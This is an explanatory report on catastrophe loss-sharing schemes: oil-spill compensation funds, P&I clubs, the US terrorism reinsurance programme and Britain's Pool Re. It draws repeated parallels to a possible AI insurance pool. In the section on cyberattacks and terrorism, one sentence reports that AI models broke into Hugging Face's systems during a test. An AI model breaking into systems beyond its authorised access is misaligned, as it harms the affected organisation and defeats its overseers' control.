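The payout cap was far too low to cover the losses from the Prestige, a tanker that broke up off north-west Spain in November 2002 and spread heavy fuel oil along the Spanish and French coasts. The losses came to well over €1 billion, but the cap at the time was SDR 135 million, or €171.5 million. The IOPC Funds (2024) put the shipowner's part of the capped amount at €22.8 million, leaving €148.7 million for the 1992 Fund to pay.

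When valid claims exceed the limit, the fund must treat all claimants equally, so it pays each the same percentage of their claim. If valid claims came to €1 billion, €171.5 million would cover about 17% of each one. But nobody knows the total until experts have assessed the claims, and the fund could run out if it paid early claimants too much, so it starts with a cautious percentage and raises it later if it can. For the Prestige, it started at 15% in 2003 and later moved to 30%. At 15%, a fishing business with €20,000 of proven losses would have received €3,000. The Spanish government compensated many victims itself and then claimed from the fund, so taxpayers bore much of the shortfall.

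The case was still open at the end of 2025. By then the fund had paid £106.6 million in compensation and spent another £24.9 million handling the claims.

After the Erika spill, governments agreed to raise the limits by about 50%, but the increase took effect in November 2003, a year too late for the victims of the Prestige. In March 2005 they added the optional Supplementary Fund, which raises the total available to more than five times what it was for the Prestige. The fund has never paid a claim, so its members have contributed only small sums for administration.

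### How shipowners took back part of the cost

Oil companies alone finance the Supplementary Fund, so creating it could have shifted more of the cost of large spills to them. The shipowners' insurers responded in 2006 with two voluntary agreements, and amended versions of both took effect in February 2017.

The Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA) applies to ships whose liability limits under the treaty are very low. The 1992 Fund still pays the victims, but the shipowner then reimburses it until the owner has paid a total of SDR 20 million ($26.6 million). When the 498-ton Terranova sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, the treaty limited its owner's liability to SDR 4.51 million. STOPIA raises the owner's share to as much as SDR 20 million, but the IOPC Funds expect claims to exceed that amount too.

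The Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA) applies to tankers of every size and requires the owner to repay half of what the Supplementary Fund pays. In the $3 billion spill above, that fund would pay about $727 million and recover about $364 million from the owner. The owner's total cost would rise from $27 million to about $391 million, but victims would still receive at most $997 million in total.

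The agreements also provide for a review of the split every ten years. If either industry has borne more than 60% of the cost, the parties are supposed to correct the imbalance. According to the insurer Steamship Mutual, a study of claims from 1978 to 2003 found that the two sides had paid roughly equal amounts overall. The 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86%, but the parties changed nothing because claims from the Hebei Spirit, a tanker that spilled oil off South Korea in 2007, were still unsettled. According to minutes of the November 2025 meetings (IOPC Funds, 2025), the insurers planned to report on the next ten years of claims in late 2026. The delay suggests that a cost-sharing formula has little effect when the parties can postpone applying it.

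### How the shipowners' clubs share large claims

Shipowners buy most of this insurance from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Each club is a mutual insurer, owned by the firms it insures. The largest clubs belong to the International Group of P&I Associations, whose members insure about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage. Some proposals for an AI industry pool use these clubs as a model.

A club pays the first part of each claim alone. This retention is $10 million for the year that began on February 20, 2026, according to a circular from Steamship Mutual. The clubs share the next layer, which in recent years has covered the part of a claim up to $100 million. Above that they buy reinsurance together. If a shipowner lost its liability cap after a US spill and faced a $300 million claim, its club would pay $10 million, the clubs together would pay $90 million, and the reinsurance programme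 would cover the remaining $200 million. The clubs carry part of that programme themselves through Hydra, a captive insurer they own jointly.

Each club charges its members for the joint reinsurance at a rate per gross ton. For 2026/27, tankers that carry persistent oil pay $0.5758 a ton, so the 30,000-ton tanker owes $17,274 for the year. According to Skuld's *Renewal Update II* (2025), that rate includes Hydra's premium and "overspill" cover for the largest claims.

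These rates vary with risk, but only by type of ship. The clubs adjust them based on each category's past claims on the reinsurance (UK P&I Club, 2025). For 2026/27 they cut the rate for persistent-oil tankers by 8% and raised the rate for container ships by 15%. Two tankers of the same type and tonnage pay the same amount for this layer, even if one has a much worse safety record. A club can charge the less safe tanker more when it sets its own premiums, and it has reason to, because the other members pay for a careless owner's claims.

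### Tankers outside the system

This split depends on the shipowner having real insurance. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had no insurer, and by the end of 2025 investigators had not established who owned it. Angolan authorities arrested its tug, the Solo Creed, in May 2024, but it escaped that November and has not been found.

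The 1992 Fund had nevertheless paid victims about £4.9 million by the end of 2025, after receiving 357 claims for $48.5 million. Trinidad and Tobago is one of the countries whose companies contribute nothing, so importers elsewhere will bear the whole loss. If an insured tanker of the same size had caused the spill, its owner would have owed about $6 million under the treaty, or up to $26.6 million if it had joined STOPIA.

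A much larger spill of this kind is possible because hundreds of tankers now carry sanctioned oil, much of it Russian, with doubtful insurance or none. Sanctions prevent many of the International Group's clubs from insuring ships that carry Russian crude as they once did. The IOPC Funds' *The potential impact of sanctions on the international liability and compensation regime* (2026) put this "shadow fleet" at roughly 600 to 1,100 vessels. Many are old and poorly maintained, and some fly the flag of a country that never registered them. In January 2026, two of these tankers got into difficulty in the Mediterranean while fully laden and needed help from tugs. One was carrying 116,000 cubic metres of crude, more than the Prestige had on board.

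The treaties contain no exemption for sanctioned cargo, so the funds would have to compensate victims of a spill from one of these ships. They might also have to pay the owner's share if the owner had no valid insurance or if sanctions stopped its insurer from opening a bank account to pay claims. Oil companies would then lose the contribution they normally get from shipowners, but victims would be no better off, because the limit on total compensation would stay the same.

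The funds can do little to prevent this, since they have no authority over ships. In November 2024 their member states adopted resolutions on the danger, and in March 2025 the funds published guidance on tracing the owners and insurers of uninsured ships after a spill. They have also urged governments to check insurance certificates more carefully. At the November 2025 meetings, Türkiye encouraged governments to share lists of reliable insurers. Several delegations agreed, but others thought existing rules were enough or preferred to leave the matter to the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency. Russia argued that the sanctions themselves had caused the problem.

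Several governments have taken stronger action on their own by boarding, detaining or seizing suspected shadow tankers, and in February 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on an insurer for covering them. Port checks can catch tankers that call there, but not those that only pass along the coast on their way to another country. The levy also gives importers no reason to avoid these ships, because importers pay the same contribution per tonne of oil whether or not the tanker was insured.

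## How does the US government share terrorism losses with insurers?

Since 2002 the US government has promised to pay a large part of the insured losses from a major terrorist attack, once insurers have paid a first share. It charges insurers nothing in advance, but if it ever has to pay, it recovers some or all of the money through a surcharge on business insurance. So far it has paid nothing, because no attack has qualified.

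Before September 11, 2001, commercial policies usually covered terrorism in the same way as fire, at no extra cost. The attacks caused insured losses of about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of them, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that helps run the programme. Reinsurers and insurers then began excluding terrorism from their policies. Webel (2025) told Congress in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that cover became difficult to find at nearly any price. Congress feared at the time that construction and property sales would stall without it.

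The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most types of commercial policy, including property, general liability and workers' compensation. The terms can't differ materially from those for other causes of loss. In return, the government reinsures part of the risk. The Act doesn't set the price of the cover, and businesses can decline to buy it.

Insurers can still exclude some kinds of damage whatever the cause. Most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage, so a business with terrorism cover might collect nothing after an attack with a radioactive "dirty bomb". The government would pay nothing either, because it only reimburses insurers for claims they have paid. A general exclusion for AI losses, like those many insurers have filed, would presumably have the same effect. Workers' compensation is an exception,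 because state laws don't let insurers exclude terrorism from it.

### From attack to payment

The US government shares losses from an attack only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the act must be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and must generally cause damage within the United States. The people responsible must have been trying to coerce the civilian population, or to influence the US government by coercion. The Treasury Secretary can't certify an act that causes $5 million or less of property and casualty losses. Acts in a war declared by Congress don't qualify either, except for workers' compensation losses. Courts can't review the Treasury Secretary's decision.

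Each insurer then pays a deductible, or retention. This equals 20% of the premiums it earned in the previous calendar year on all the types of policy the programme covers, not just the part it charged for terrorism. Those premiums came to $327 billion across the industry in 2025, so the deductibles for 2026 add up to about $65 billion. But one attack is very unlikely to affect every insurer, so federal payments would probably start at a much smaller loss.

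The government also pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the calendar year. This programme trigger matters most to small insurers. An insurer with $100 million of relevant premiums has a deductible of only $20 million, but it would have to pay all of a $150 million loss if no other insurer had claims.

Once losses pass both thresholds, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above its deductible. If insured losses exceed $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays any of the excess, so policyholders would have to bear it.

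Suppose an attack causes $50 billion of insured losses, and the affected insurers earned $100 billion of relevant premiums in the previous year. Their deductibles total $20 billion. If each insurer's losses exceed its deductible, $30 billion remains. The government pays 80% of that, or $24 billion, and the insurers pay the other $6 billion, which brings their total to $26 billion including deductibles.

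### Getting the money back

After paying insurers, the government may have to recover its money from the industry's customers, a process called recoupment. The calculation uses an industry retention, which Treasury sets each year at the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If the insured loss is smaller than that, the formula uses the loss instead. Treasury subtracts what insurers have already borne and must collect 140% of the difference:

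Mandatory recoupment = 1.4 × [min(A, L) − U]

Here A is the industry retention, L is the insured loss, and U is the part of the loss that insurers bore. In the example, Treasury must collect 1.4 × ($50 billion − $26 billion), or $33.6 billion, which is $9.6 billion more than it paid out.

Insurers collect this money by adding a surcharge to every policy of a type the programme covers, even if the customer declined terrorism cover. If premiums stayed at their 2025 level and Treasury spread the $33.6 billion over three years, the surcharge would be about 3.4%. A business that pays $20,000 a year for insurance would owe an extra $685 a year. Treasury can vary the surcharge by type of insurance and by location, but a business doesn't earn a discount by protecting its own building.

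This table applies the 2026 rules to attacks of different sizes. It assumes that the affected insurers always have $100 billion of relevant premiums and that each insurer's losses exceed its deductible in the three larger attacks.

| Insured loss | Insurers bear | Government pays at first | Mandatory recoupment | Government's net cost | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
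| $50 billion | $26 billion | $24 billion | $33.6 billion | Gain of $9.6 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $31.8 billion | $32.2 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | $31.8 billion | $32.2 billion | $50 billion |

For the $50 billion attack, the government is in effect a lender, because commercial policyholders repay everything it spends and more. It bears a large part of the cost only when losses are much bigger. Even then, the Secretary may choose to recoup the rest through a surcharge, which Webel notes can't exceed 3%.

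The US terrorism programme has no reserve at all, unlike Britain's, so the first federal payments would come from general government money.

### How renewals moved the cost to insurers

Congress intended the programme to last three years, to give insurers time to learn how to price terrorism risk themselves. It has since renewed the programme four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and made insurers responsible for more of the loss.

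| Rule | Original Act | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer deductible | 7% of relevant premiums | 20% |
| Federal share above the deductible | 90% | 80% |
| Programme trigger | None | $200 million |
| Minimum loss for certification | $5 million | $5 million |
| Annual payout cap | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Under the original terms, the insurers in the $50 billion example would have paid $11.3 billion, less than half of what they would pay today.

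The 2015 renewal had an even larger effect on recoupment. It raised the industry retention in stages from $27.5 billion to $37.5 billion, then tied it to insurers' deductibles. It also increased the recoupment rate from 133% to 140%, according to FindLaw's *An Overview of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. If insurers still bore $26 billion in the example, mandatory recoupment under the old retention and rate would be about $2 billion instead of $33.6 billion.

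The industry's share now grows without a vote in Congress. Deductibles rise with premiums, and the industry retention went from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. The $100 billion payout cap has lost value to inflation. Webel calculates that it would be nearly $180 billion today if Congress had adjusted it for inflation since 2002.

Congress has expanded the programme once, in 2007, when it added attacks with no foreign connection. The Federal Insurance Office has seen no sign that the higher deductibles drove insurers out of the market. But a trade group for mutual insurers warned the office that another large increase in deductibles could make terrorism cover a "bet the company" risk for all but the biggest insurers.

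### Why has no attack qualified?

The Boston Marathon bombing is the best-known attack that Treasury didn't certify. In April 2013, two bombs near the finish line killed three people and injured hundreds, and President Obama called the bombing an act of terrorism the next day. Much of the cost was medical, and the Act doesn't cover health insurance. Commercial property and casualty claims appear to have stayed below the $5 million minimum.

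The bombing showed that an attack can be terrorism in the ordinary sense without qualifying under the Act. Treasury also had no deadline for deciding, so insurers and their customers couldn't be sure whether it might still certify the attack. This uncertainty mattered even for businesses without terrorism cover, because many of their policies excluded only certified attacks.

In 2015 Congress ordered Treasury to write rules with a timeline for certifying acts of terrorism. But Representative Mike Flood complained in June 2026 that the process still had no active deadlines, according to the Congressional Record (2026). His bill, H.R. 7128, would require Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting a review and to decide within 90 days of the notice. Treasury could extend a review up to a year after the damage occurred. The bill doesn't say when a review must start, so Treasury could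 still leave an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing without a decision.

The programme will expire on December 31, 2027, unless Congress renews it again. H.R. 7128 would extend it to the end of 2034 and raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029, but would not change the deductible or the federal share. The House passed the bill on June 29, 2026, by 373 votes to 15 (*US House Passes Bill to Reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). It was awaiting Senate action in early July, according to IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026). A bipartisan Senate bill would extend the programme to the same date without other changes.

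Renewing the programme close to its deadline can disrupt the market. One-year policies sold during 2027 will run into 2028, so insurers may add clauses that cancel terrorism cover if the programme ends. The programme has lapsed once, for 12 days around the start of 2015, and clauses of this kind took effect.

According to a budget estimate in the Congressional Record, H.R. 7128 would reduce the federal deficit by more than $1 billion. This is probably partly because the 140% rule lets the government collect more than it pays out. The saving depends on the size and timing of any attacks, and a catastrophic attack could still cost taxpayers tens of billions of dollars.

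### Has the programme worked?

Treasury concluded in its June 2026 report that the programme has kept terrorism insurance available and affordable. Excluding workers' compensation, where terrorism cover is compulsory, 75% of policies of the relevant types include some terrorism cover. Charges for this cover make up only about 1.2% of what US insurers earn on these types of policy, and roughly 31% of insurers include it in broader policies at no extra charge. Treasury also concluded that private insurers still couldn't absorb the risk alone.

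The evidence that terrorism cover is available is good, because Treasury collects data from nearly the whole market. It is harder to know what would happen without the programme. Treasury relies partly on comments from insurers, brokers and property owners, who benefit from free federal reinsurance. Webel suggests that insurers who provide the cover free may think many of their customers face little risk, and that competition might keep some of it on sale without federal help. The market's reaction in 2001 and the exclusions in 2015 suggest that many insurers would still withdraw. There has never been a claim, so nobody knows how quickly or smoothly the government would pay.

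Insurers have done well financially so far. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that they earned $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025 and captives earned another $13.1 billion. The government received none of this money for its reinsurance. The premiums have helped build insurers' capital, but insurers don't have to set them aside for a future attack.

### Rehearsing an attack

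Terrorism is too rare for insurers to estimate losses from past claims, so every year since 2017 Treasury has asked them to work through an imaginary attack. Treasury specifies the location, the type of attack, the extent of the damage, and the number of deaths and injuries. Each insurer must estimate what it would owe under its current policies. It then splits the total between its deductible, the federal share and its 20% share above the deductible, and reports how much its private reinsurers would cover. Treasury excuses small insurers from the exercise.

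In 2026 the imaginary attack was a combined physical and cyber assault on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, that also disrupted the cloud services running on them. Insurers estimated these losses:

| Type of insurer | Within deductibles | Federal share | Insurers' share above deductibles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign specialist insurers | $3.75 billion | $1.50 billion | $0.38 billion | $5.63 billion |
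| Captives | $1.91 billion | $2.25 billion | $0.56 billion | $4.72 billion |
| Larger US insurers | $2.85 billion | $1.10 billion | $0.27 billion | $4.23 billion |
| All | $8.52 billion | $4.85 billion | $1.22 billion | $14.58 billion |

Cyber claims made up nearly 90% of the total, far more than damage to the buildings and injuries to workers. Treasury would have to recoup 140% of its $4.85 billion, or about $6.8 billion, from commercial policyholders.

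The formula most benefits captives, the subsidiaries that companies use to insure themselves. Captives usually collect little in premiums, so their deductibles are low. In the exercise's Ashburn attack, the government would pay almost half of captives' losses but only about a quarter of the larger US insurers' losses. In the previous year's exercise, an attack on Newark, New Jersey, captives received 98% of the federal money. A large company can therefore get federal help with its own losses through its captive after a fairly small retention, as long as the industry's total losses exceed the trigger.

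These estimates leave out claims under liability policies. Treasury has not asked about those claims since 2020 because it considers them too hard to predict when a third party carries out the attack. Liability made up about 12% of insured losses from September 11, according to an industry estimate, but it could be a much larger share of the losses from an AI catastrophe.

### When is a cyberattack terrorism?

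A cyberattack can qualify as terrorism, since the Act refers to danger to property or infrastructure and doesn't specify a weapon. Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the programme applies to cyber insurance if the policy is one of the covered types. Some cyber policies count as professional liability insurance, which the Act excludes.

The motive test is harder to meet. Criminals who lock a company's files for ransom usually want money, not a change in government policy. Investigators may take months to identify the attackers, and if a foreign state was behind the attack, the insurer may refuse the claim under a war exclusion. Accidents can't qualify because they have no coercive purpose. Examples include the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 and OpenAI's test in July 2026, when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The programme might pay if terrorists used an AI system to attack a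 power grid, but not if the system caused the same damage by mistake.

The deductible is also a poor fit for cyber losses. An insurer with $10 billion of relevant premiums has a $2 billion deductible, even if only $200 million of those premiums come from cyber policies. It could therefore lose ten times its cyber premiums before the government paid anything.

Treasury has used a computer model to estimate insured losses from cyberterrorism. In one scenario, terrorists release a ransomware worm (malicious software that locks files and spreads by itself) through a flaw in a common operating system. The model covered 61 insurers with $4.17 billion in annual cyber premiums. Insured losses averaged $239 million a year but reached $49.2 billion, almost twelve times annual premiums, in a 1-in-1,000 year. The model did not account for policy exclusions, so insurers' actual losses could be smaller.

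### The proposal for a separate cyber programme

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposed in a comment to Treasury that the government reinsure cyber losses under a separate law (*2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, 2026). The government would start paying once insured cyber losses across the industry passed a set amount, and no official would have to certify an attack or establish its motive. An accident like the CrowdStrike outage could therefore qualify if it was large enough.

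Most of the other features resemble those of the terrorism programme. Each insurer would bear a retention and a small share of the losses above it. The law would cap the government's total liability, and the government would recover its payments afterward through a surcharge on policies. FDD prefers a surcharge to an advance premium, at least in the early years, because nobody has enough data to set a fair price. FDD would also let Treasury adjust the retention and sharing percentages by regulation as the market changes.

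The argument for the plan is that losses are correlated. Many policyholders could have losses at the same time because three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies lead the cloud computing market. This is a problem for reinsurers as well as insurers. FDD argues that AI tools that find software flaws are making it worse, because attackers could exploit a new flaw at thousands of organisations at once.

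The programme would cover only risks that insurers already accept, so policies could still exclude war. Cheaper insurance wouldn't by itself make companies more secure, and FDD notes that insurers still rely mainly on what customers tell them about their own defences. The programme would therefore require participating insurers to share anonymised incident data, in the hope of learning which precautions work.

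FDD urged Treasury to use its June 2026 report to recommend the programme to Congress. Some energy insurers and commercial property owners also told Treasury they favoured a separate scheme for cyber losses. State insurance regulators were more doubtful, saying the cyber market was still developing and had no shortage of cover like the one after September 11. In the report, Treasury mentions the calls for a separate programme but doesn't endorse them, and says only that catastrophic cyber losses need further evaluation.

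## How does Britain's terrorism pool build a reserve before the state pays?

Britain's terrorism pool, Pool Re, builds its reserve by collecting premiums every year, whereas the US programme charges nothing until after an attack. Pool Re reinsures insurers against terrorist damage to commercial property in England, Scotland and Wales. By March 2026 its fund had grown to £7.4 billion. The Treasury has promised to cover any losses beyond what the fund can pay, without limit, but Pool Re has never needed this money.

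The insurance industry and the government set up Pool Re in 1993, during the Provisional IRA's bombing campaign in England. A bomb had wrecked the Baltic Exchange in the City of London in April 1992, and another devastated nearby Bishopsgate a year later. Losses were so large that businesses in the major cities could no longer insure their buildings, according to Pool Re's latest annual report (2026). Pool Re is a mutual owned by the insurers that buy its reinsurance, with more than 100 members, including Lloyd's syndicates and captives. Official statisticians nevertheless classified it as part of the public sector in 2020 because the Treasury backs it, a classification that Pool Re's *Annual Report 2020* (2022) calls "unavoidable".

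### Why members must pass on every risk

A Pool Re member must quote for terrorism cover whenever a commercial property customer asks for it. It must then reinsure every eligible policy with Pool Re under the "cede all business" rule (Pool Re, 2024). Without this rule, an insurer could reinsure only office towers in central London and keep the premiums from warehouses in the countryside. Pool Re would end up with the worst risks and have to raise its prices, which would give insurers a reason to keep even more of the safer policies.

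Similarly, a company that wants terrorism cover must generally buy it for all its eligible property, so it can't insure only its London headquarters.

Businesses don't have to buy terrorism cover, and 19 out of 20 small and medium-sized businesses don't have it. In April 2026 Pool Re began offering insurers a discount if they include terrorism in these customers' standard policies at little or no extra cost. Insurers need six to nine months to change their systems, so it is too early to say how many businesses will gain cover.

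### From the insurer's retention to the Treasury

The table shows the layers that stood behind Pool Re's members on March 31, 2026, and how they would divide a £20 billion loss if every insurer used up its retention.

| Layer, starting from the bottom | Amount available | Share of a £20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' retentions | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
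| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion |
| Reinsurance that Pool Re buys | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion | £6.99 billion |
| Premiums already paid to the Treasury | £2.37 billion | £2.37 billion |
| Further Treasury support | Unlimited | £6.89 billion |

The Treasury would start paying once losses passed about £10.7 billion, but it would first return money that Pool Re had already paid it. Taxpayers would have to provide new money only if losses passed about £13.1 billion.

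Pool Re sets a minimum retention for each insurer every year. The starting point is the insurer's share of all the premiums Pool Re receives:

Insurer's minimum retention = retention for the whole scheme × (insurer's premium ÷ all members' premiums)

If the scheme's retention were £500 million, an insurer that paid 2% of the premiums would have to bear at least £10 million. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer can set a higher minimum, and an insurer can choose to keep more of the risk in return for a lower premium.

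Each insurer has one retention for conventional attacks and another for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. In one of the guide's examples, an insurer's retentions are £7.5 million and £5 million. If its claims from a bomb total £14.6 million, the insurer pays £7.5 million and Pool Re pays the other £7.1 million. In any year, an insurer pays at most the higher of its two retentions, however many attacks occur.

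Retentions across the scheme rose from £275 million before April 2025 to £452 million, and then to £536 million in April 2026. They are still far smaller than the roughly $65 billion of deductibles in the US programme, even allowing for the much larger American market. In return for their premiums, British insurers get reinsurance that starts at a much lower level of losses.

The private market now accepts some of the terrorism risk it refused in 1993. *Pool Re finalises renewal of £2.75bn retrocession placement* (Gallin, 2026) reports that Pool Re's current reinsurance contract runs for 36 months and involves 65 companies. Reinsurance cost Pool Re £52.2 million in the year to March 2026, about 2% of the maximum it could collect from that cover. In April 2026, Pool Re issued a second £100 million catastrophe bond, which doubled the amount that bond investors could lose after a major attack.

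None of these layers pays unless the Treasury certifies the event as terrorism. The people responsible must have acted for, or in connection with, an organisation that tries to overthrow or influence a government by force. If the Treasury refuses, Pool Re can take the dispute to a panel of three arbitrators, led by a retired senior judge, and the panel's decision is final. In 2026 the Treasury certified an arson attack at a north London synagogue. The claim was too small for Pool Re to pay anything, but it counted towards the insurer's retention for the year.

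### Is the Treasury's money a loan?

Pool Re describes the guarantee, a form of reinsurance for reinsurers called retrocession, as an unlimited loan facility. But under HM Treasury's *2025 Retrocession Agreement* (2025), Pool Re has to repay only the support that exceeds the total premiums it has paid for the guarantee. It owes this excess as an extra premium, with interest at two percentage points above SONIA, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in sterling.

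The Treasury can demand this money only when Pool Re's reserves, as the agreement defines them, exceed £1 billion. The debt lapses if they stay below that level until a set deadline, which would be the end of 2029 for an attack in the year from April 2026. The Treasury could then count the same payments again when working out what Pool Re owed for later years, but it would lose the interest accrued on the lapsed debt.

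After the £20 billion loss in the table, Pool Re would owe £6.89 billion. If SONIA were 3%, interest would be about £345 million a year, more than the £267 million members paid in premiums in 2025–26. Pool Re would probably raise its prices, but it would also need to rebuild its reserves before repaying anything. If a loss moderately exceeded Pool Re's funds, the government's payment would work much like a loan. After an enormous attack, taxpayers might wait decades for their money and never recover all of it.

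### What Pool Re pays for the guarantee

The Treasury receives half the premiums members pay, plus a quarter of Pool Re's annual profit. In the year to March 2026, these came to £131.9 million and £101.2 million, a total of £233.1 million, or 87% of Pool Re's premium revenue.

Together with the £52.2 million for private reinsurance, that was more than members paid in. The fund still grew because its investments earned £493.5 million. Pool Re also returns some of its profit to members, who received £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025.

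The Treasury charges for its guarantee based on Pool Re's income, not on an estimate of the risk to the state. When Pool Re cut its rates by an average of 14% in October 2022, the Treasury's half of each premium also fell, although its guarantee remained unlimited. Still, the Treasury has collected £2.37 billion for carrying this risk.

The reserve's growth was also due in large part to luck. Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 attacks since 1993, an average of less than £20 million a year. If a huge attack had happened in the first few years, when the fund was nearly empty, the Treasury would have had to pay most of the cost.

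### From zones to modelled prices

Until April 2025 Pool Re charged a set rate for each property according to its zone, with the highest rates in central London. These rates partly reflected risk, but not the danger of insuring many buildings close together. An insurer covering ten £50 million offices on the same street would have paid the same premium as one covering ten such offices spread across different towns in the same zone, although a single truck bomb could hit all ten buildings on the street. Pool Re's *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024) acknowledged that the tariff did not account for the shape and size of an insurer's portfolio or how much risk it added to the pool.

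Pool Re now uses a computer model of terrorist attacks to set one annual price for each insurer's whole portfolio. The price also depends on how much of the risk the insurer keeps. If an insurer's modelled risk rises sharply, a smoothing mechanism phases in the price increase.

The redesign was part of a deal with the government. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2022) reported that Pool Re had agreed to return more risk to private insurers in exchange for the Treasury keeping its guarantee unlimited. The near doubling of retentions suggests that Pool Re has returned more risk as agreed.

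These contributions reflect risk more closely than before, but the risk is the insurer's. A building's owner therefore has a financial reason to improve security only if the model accounts for the improvement and the insurer passes on the saving.

### Did anyone get a discount for better security?

Pool Re has supported premium discounts for businesses that assess their own security with an online tool called VSAT. It reported a 40% increase in the tool's use in the period to March 2024. The discounts may still have been rare, because use could have started from a very low base. Completing an assessment also doesn't prove that a business became safer.

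The discounts listed in the guide to the redesigned scheme reward customers for buying less cover, whether or not their buildings have better locks, barriers or guards. An insurer gets 3% to 10% off for a location where the policy limits the payout to less than 80% of the value insured.

Pool Re has developed a score for individual sites, based on how likely terrorists are to want to attack a site and how able they are to do it, and has built this into its pricing model. But the owner of an office near an embassy can do little to change either. Pool Re's consultants completed six security projects for large policyholders in 2025–26, a small number for a scheme that reinsures £2.3 trillion of property and business income.

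A more direct incentive may come from Martyn's Law, a 2025 Act that requires many public venues to prepare for attacks. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, has suggested that insurers could use a recognised rating of compliance in their underwriting, but the security industry has yet to create such a rating system.

### Cyberattacks and lost trade

Pool Re originally covered physical damage and the loss of business that followed from it. Since 2018 it has also covered damage that terrorists cause by remote digital means. If they hacked a factory's controls and made a boiler explode, the owner could claim for the building and the business lost while production was interrupted. Pool Re doesn't cover lost data or money, so it wouldn't pay if the hackers wiped the factory's files and stopped production without physically breaking anything.

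In 2019 Pool Re added cover for businesses that lose trade because of terrorism even though their premises are undamaged. The need for it had become clear after the London Bridge attack of June 2017, when police cordons shut nearby businesses for days. A business can now claim if the authorities block access to its premises, or for up to three months if an attack within a mile keeps customers away. The extension excludes cyberattacks, so it wouldn't cover a shop that lost sales because terrorists had disabled its payment system.

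The market has been slow to use the newer cover for lost trade without damage. Pool Re has cut its price for this cover by 60%, lowered the retention, and now lets small businesses buy it for terrorism even if they don't have it for other causes. In August 2025, HM Treasury (2025) published guidance that clarified the scheme's scope, including that it may cover hoaxes, which the members' guide had ruled out.

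Pool Re also excludes bodily injury claims, property in Northern Ireland and private households. Like the US programme, it doesn't cover accidents.

### How do the Australian and French pools compare?

Australia and France set up terrorism pools soon after September 11. Australia's is a public corporation, while France's, GAREAT, is an industry body that covers large commercial properties. Their figures in this table are rounded and date from the early 2020s.

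| | Britain (2026) | Australia | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy base | Modelled risk of each insurer's portfolio | Share of property premiums, highest in big city centres | Share of property premiums, higher for larger properties |
| Retention | £536 million across all insurers | Up to about A$200 million across all insurers | Several hundred million euros, shared by members |
| Pool size, including reinsurance | About £10 billion | About A$4 billion | €2 billion to €3 billion |
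| State commitment | Unlimited, partly repayable | A$10 billion | Unlimited, through the state reinsurer CCR |
| Price of guarantee | 50% of premiums plus 25% of profit | Annual fee | Share of premiums |

Australia protects its taxpayers by capping the government's guarantee. If losses exceeded what the pool and the government could pay, the government could reduce claims proportionately, and policyholders would bear the shortfall. Britain and France protect policyholders fully, which leaves the state with an open-ended risk.

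### Can an existing pool start to reduce risk?

Public-private pools have been better at sharing losses than preventing them. Schernberg (2026), in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, compared 14 schemes for natural disasters, terrorism and other perils. She found that many, including Pool Re and the US terrorism programme, had restored or expanded cover, but that too many had acted as passive "shock absorbers". Governments often made insurance affordable before doing much to reduce the danger, and sometimes instead of reducing it.

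Schernberg recommends that pools charge according to risk by default, and that governments help people who can't afford the price through separate, visible subsidies. She also recommends that policy terms and claims handling reward precautions. She doesn't expect these incentives to be enough, because individual owners can't build a city's flood defences or write its building codes. Governments would have to do both and plan the insurance scheme around them.

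Adding these duties later can be difficult. The US flood insurance programme kept prices low in dangerous areas, which sustained building there. Attempts to bring back risk-based prices caused a political backlash because people who had bought homes on the old terms stood to lose. A new pool would have no such customers, which is a good reason to include risk-based contributions from the start.

The Geneva Association, which published the study, is a body of insurance chief executives, and Pool Re's chief executive was one of the study's advisers. The association's members would benefit from the arrangement it favours, in which the state covers only what private insurers can't. The study's evidence that pools restored cover is stronger than its evidence about prevention, because the schemes it compares cover such different dangers that the comparison can't isolate how a pricing rule affects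 losses.

Pool Re can also pay for prevention directly. Its agreement with the Treasury lets it spend up to 1% of its assets a year, or roughly £75 million, on projects to reduce terrorism risk without needing permission. It has separately committed about £128 million to venture capital funds that invest in security technology. These investments could make attacks less likely or less damaging for everyone, including businesses that never bought terrorism insurance.

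## How do nuclear operators insure one another?

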